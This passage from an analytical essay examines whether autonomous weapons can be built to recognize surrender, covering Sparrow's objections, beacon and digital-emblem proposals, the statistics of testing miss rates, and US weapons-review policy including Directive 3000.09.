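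Sparrow objects that a weapon allowed to attack only people who are firing couldn't be used against units that are moving or holding an important position, and that enemy troops would soon learn to stop firing when it came near. Both objections are about military value, and neither is a reason to think the weapon would attack people who have surrendered. For a weapon that targets people, the conduct rule with a check for protected signs seems to be the best candidate for a specification.

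### Human approval of each strike

Other proposals try to avoid the recognition problem. The most familiar is to have a person approve every strike. Like referring suspected surrenders to an operator, this requires a working data link and enough time. Sparrow also objects that a weapon that needs permission isn't autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, so the army would be giving up the autonomy it wanted.

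That description is fair, but the objection is weak, because an army can let software search for targets and still require a person's approval for strikes on people. A warship defending itself against missiles has to react quickly, but a drone hovering over a soldier on foot can often wait a few seconds for an answer. The serious difficulty is a broken link, which forces the army to choose between holding fire and trusting the machine. Approval is also worth little if the operator sees only a blurred figure for one second before approving the strike.

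### Attacking only weapons or machines

John Canning, an influential figure in the early American debate, proposed that autonomous weapons be allowed to attack only forces that are firing, other uncrewed systems, or the enemy's weapons rather than the people holding them.

A weapon that attacks only uncrewed systems never has to recognize surrender. Sparrow objected in 2015 that this limit would massively restrict the weapon's usefulness and leave little incentive to build it. The war in Ukraine has weakened that objection, because both sides now use so many cheap drones that a weapon able to destroy only drones would be valuable. Sparrow also worried that a robotic tank may look just like a crewed one. This still matters for ground vehicles and ships, but hardly for a quadcopter too small to carry anyone.

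Aiming at weapons rather than people is less promising. Canning imagined machines that would disarm soldiers without hurting them, for example by cutting up their rifles with diamond-tipped saws. Sparrow doubts that this is practical and points out that anything powerful enough to wreck a weapon will usually endanger the people beside it. A shot at a tank's cannon may kill the crew, and a shot at a naval gun may put a hole in the ship.

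He makes a similar point about arming the machines with "non-lethal" weapons. Rubber bullets can hit someone in the temple, and gas can suffocate a person with asthma. These weapons would reduce deaths, but Article 41 forbids making a protected person the object of attack, whether or not the attack is likely to kill, so the machine would still need to recognize who had surrendered.

### Using the weapons only where signals are clear

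Sparrow considers this the most promising workaround. Surrender is hardest to recognize among infantry or irregular fighters in cities and jungles. Tanks, submarines and warships have clearer signals of surrender, and machines can already recognize a warship's flags and lights reasonably well.

He objects that this, too, rules out many kinds of warfare, including the infantry fighting in which armies now most want these weapons. It also does not address feigned surrender. An army could accept losing those uses more easily than it could accept the other drawbacks in this list, because it would keep weapons that can attack valuable targets such as submarines and tanks.

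Sparrow also counts air combat as a suitable domain, because there is no widely agreed way for an aircraft to surrender. But Article 41 makes no exception for pilots, so a pilot who clearly expresses an intention to surrender is protected even without an agreed signal. The lack of such a signal means that a machine will rarely encounter this case and will probably handle it badly when it does.

### Surrender beacons

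If machines can't read human gestures, soldiers could carry a device that sends an agreed radio signal of surrender. Sparrow finds this plausible for aircraft, ships and armoured units. He doubts that every infantry unit in the world would carry one, and thinks it wildly implausible that militias and insurgents would.

His deeper objection concerns people without a working beacon. If soldiers may still surrender by raising their hands, the weapon has to recognize raised hands too, so the beacon doesn't solve the problem. If states agreed that only the beacon counts, a soldier who had lost it or whose battery had died couldn't surrender to an autonomous weapon. Sparrow thinks it is debatable whether that would be acceptable. Attacking people who are plainly trying to surrender looks like denial of quarter, but no policy can guarantee that every attempt to surrender will succeed.

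A reasonable reply is to add the beacon to the existing signs of surrender, without replacing them. Devitt and colleagues propose something like this with Whiteflag, an open protocol that uses a blockchain (a shared record that is very hard to alter) to send messages about protected people and places. They suggest that Iraqi soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War might have survived if they could have announced their surrender by beacon or text message. A signal that passes through smoke would help in the conditions where cameras perform worst.

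But the soldier's own army would have to issue the beacons, and few armies want to make surrender easy. Officers might collect the devices or punish anyone found using one. Soldiers would also be tempted to switch on their beacons whenever a drone came near. Devitt and colleagues suggest new legal restrictions on deceiving protective software, but these would be hard to enforce against someone only a drone had seen.

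### Emblems that sensors can read

In 2023, Hinck and colleagues proposed a way for machines to detect the red cross. A hospital would transmit a radar signal. An approaching weapon would use the signal and GPS to locate the sender, look up that position in a database of protected sites, and exchange a radio signal with a tag at the hospital. If everything matched, the weapon would break off the attack. A central body such as the ICRC could issue digital certificates for the emblems and revoke them after misuse, much as trusted organizations do for websites.

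A radar beacon could work for a hospital, which stays in one place and has electricity, but a wounded or surrendering soldier can't carry one. Hinck and colleagues therefore proposed tagging portable weapons instead and sparing anyone without a tag. This reverses how the beacon works, because the absence of a signal now protects people. A soldier who throws his rifle far enough away would be spared even if no camera can see his hands.

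Sparrow wrote eight years before this proposal, but his objection about universal adoption also applies to it. Militias that never tag their rifles become immune from attack, whereas lacking a beacon only prevents them from surrendering with one. Regular soldiers could get the same immunity by removing the tag or wrapping it in metal foil. No army would keep a rule that its enemies could defeat so easily, so the tags could at most supplement other evidence.

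Hinck and colleagues themselves raise several problems. A signal that automatically stops an attack is more tempting to misuse than a painted cross, which a human can compare with the building underneath. An enemy could jam a hospital's signal and leave the hospital exposed. A state could switch off the recognition feature and blame a software fault. And if a drone with a poor data link spares something because of an emblem, its operators may never find out, so they can't check whether the emblem was genuine.

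### What testing can show

Whichever design an army chose, it would want to measure how often the weapon misses a surrender. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5 percent when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* trials without a miss, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 1 percent, they need about 300 trials without a miss.

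Testers need that many trials in each condition. Three distances, day and night, clear air and smoke, and open ground and trenches make 24 combinations, which require 7,200 trials before anyone varies the gesture. Pooling the results would save effort but could hide a dangerous failure in one combination. A machine that missed 10 percent of surrenders in one combination and none in the others would have an average miss rate of only 0.4 percent. It would pass a pooled test and still be dangerous to anyone who surrendered in the combination it handled badly, such as a smoky trench at night.

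Requiring perfect scores would also reject good machines. A machine that misses one surrender in 1,000 has a 74 percent chance of passing 300 trials without a miss, but less than a one in 1,000 chance of doing so in all 24 conditions. A test plan should therefore allow some misses and run more trials. With one miss, testers need about 475 trials to show a miss rate below 1 percent.

The calculation assumes independent trials, and repeated trials with the same actor aren't independent. In the worst case, the software either always recognizes a particular person's surrender or never does. Ten actors who surrender 30 times each then count as only ten independent trials, so 300 trials without a miss can't rule out a miss rate as high as 26 percent.

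Even a test with 300 different actors would measure only how well the machine recognizes acted surrenders. The actors know that the drone won't kill them, while a real soldier may be too frightened to leave a hole in the ground. If the drone dives, he may also throw himself flat or cover his head just when the software needs to see his hands. The 3/*n* bound doesn't account for this difference, because it applies only to surrenders like the ones in the test.

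An army could narrow the gap by running the software on drones that people fly, without connecting it to the weapon, and comparing its judgements with the pilots'. Investigators could then review every disagreement. This would test the software on real surrenders in the field, though investigators would not learn of a surrender that both the pilot and the software had missed. The results would apply only to that version of the software, because a later update might change how it handles a raised arm.

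### Weapons reviews and Directive 3000.09

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether the law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The ICRC explains that reviewers must consider the weapon's normal or expected use and be able to understand and predict what it will do. If a change in its functioning affects how it selects or attacks targets, the state has to review it again. A software update that made drones less likely to accept surrender should therefore trigger a new review.

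Surrenders are part of the expected use of a drone meant to hunt infantry, so a competent reviewer ought to ask how often the drone fails to recognize them. But Article 36 prescribes no test or acceptable error rate, and it doesn't require states to publish their reviews. A reviewer could approve the drone on condition that nobody uses it against people on foot, or accept the manufacturer's assurance that it works.

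Passing a review doesn't settle whether a particular attack is lawful. The ICRC argues, mainly with civilians in mind, that a technical safeguard doesn't by itself satisfy the duty to take feasible precautions. A commander may have to choose another weapon if it would allow a human to intervene.

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and was last revised in January 2023 (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). It requires commanders and operators to use autonomous weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. Senior officials must approve some weapons before formal development and again before fielding. According to AGORA's summary, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, the directive also requires testing and a way for humans to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways.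 It doesn't prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

A drone that attacked people with their hands up could fail these requirements, since its users have to obey the law of war. But published accounts of the directive don't mention any requirement that a weapon be able to recognize surrender or that testers measure this ability. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. Outsiders can't easily check what happens in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon.

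CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 giving the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requiring annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, which was due in early September. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes the aim as ensuring that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities, which a weapon could do without being able to recognize a surrender.

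The update may also change which weapons get the extra scrutiny. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them. A narrower definition could exempt a drone from the senior approval without changing what it does to people who surrender.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been loosening other limits. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. If suppliers can't add restrictions, more depends on how the military interprets the law. Article 41 clearly protects people who surrender, but no public rule appears to specify how reliably an autonomous weapon must recognize them or how to test that reliability.
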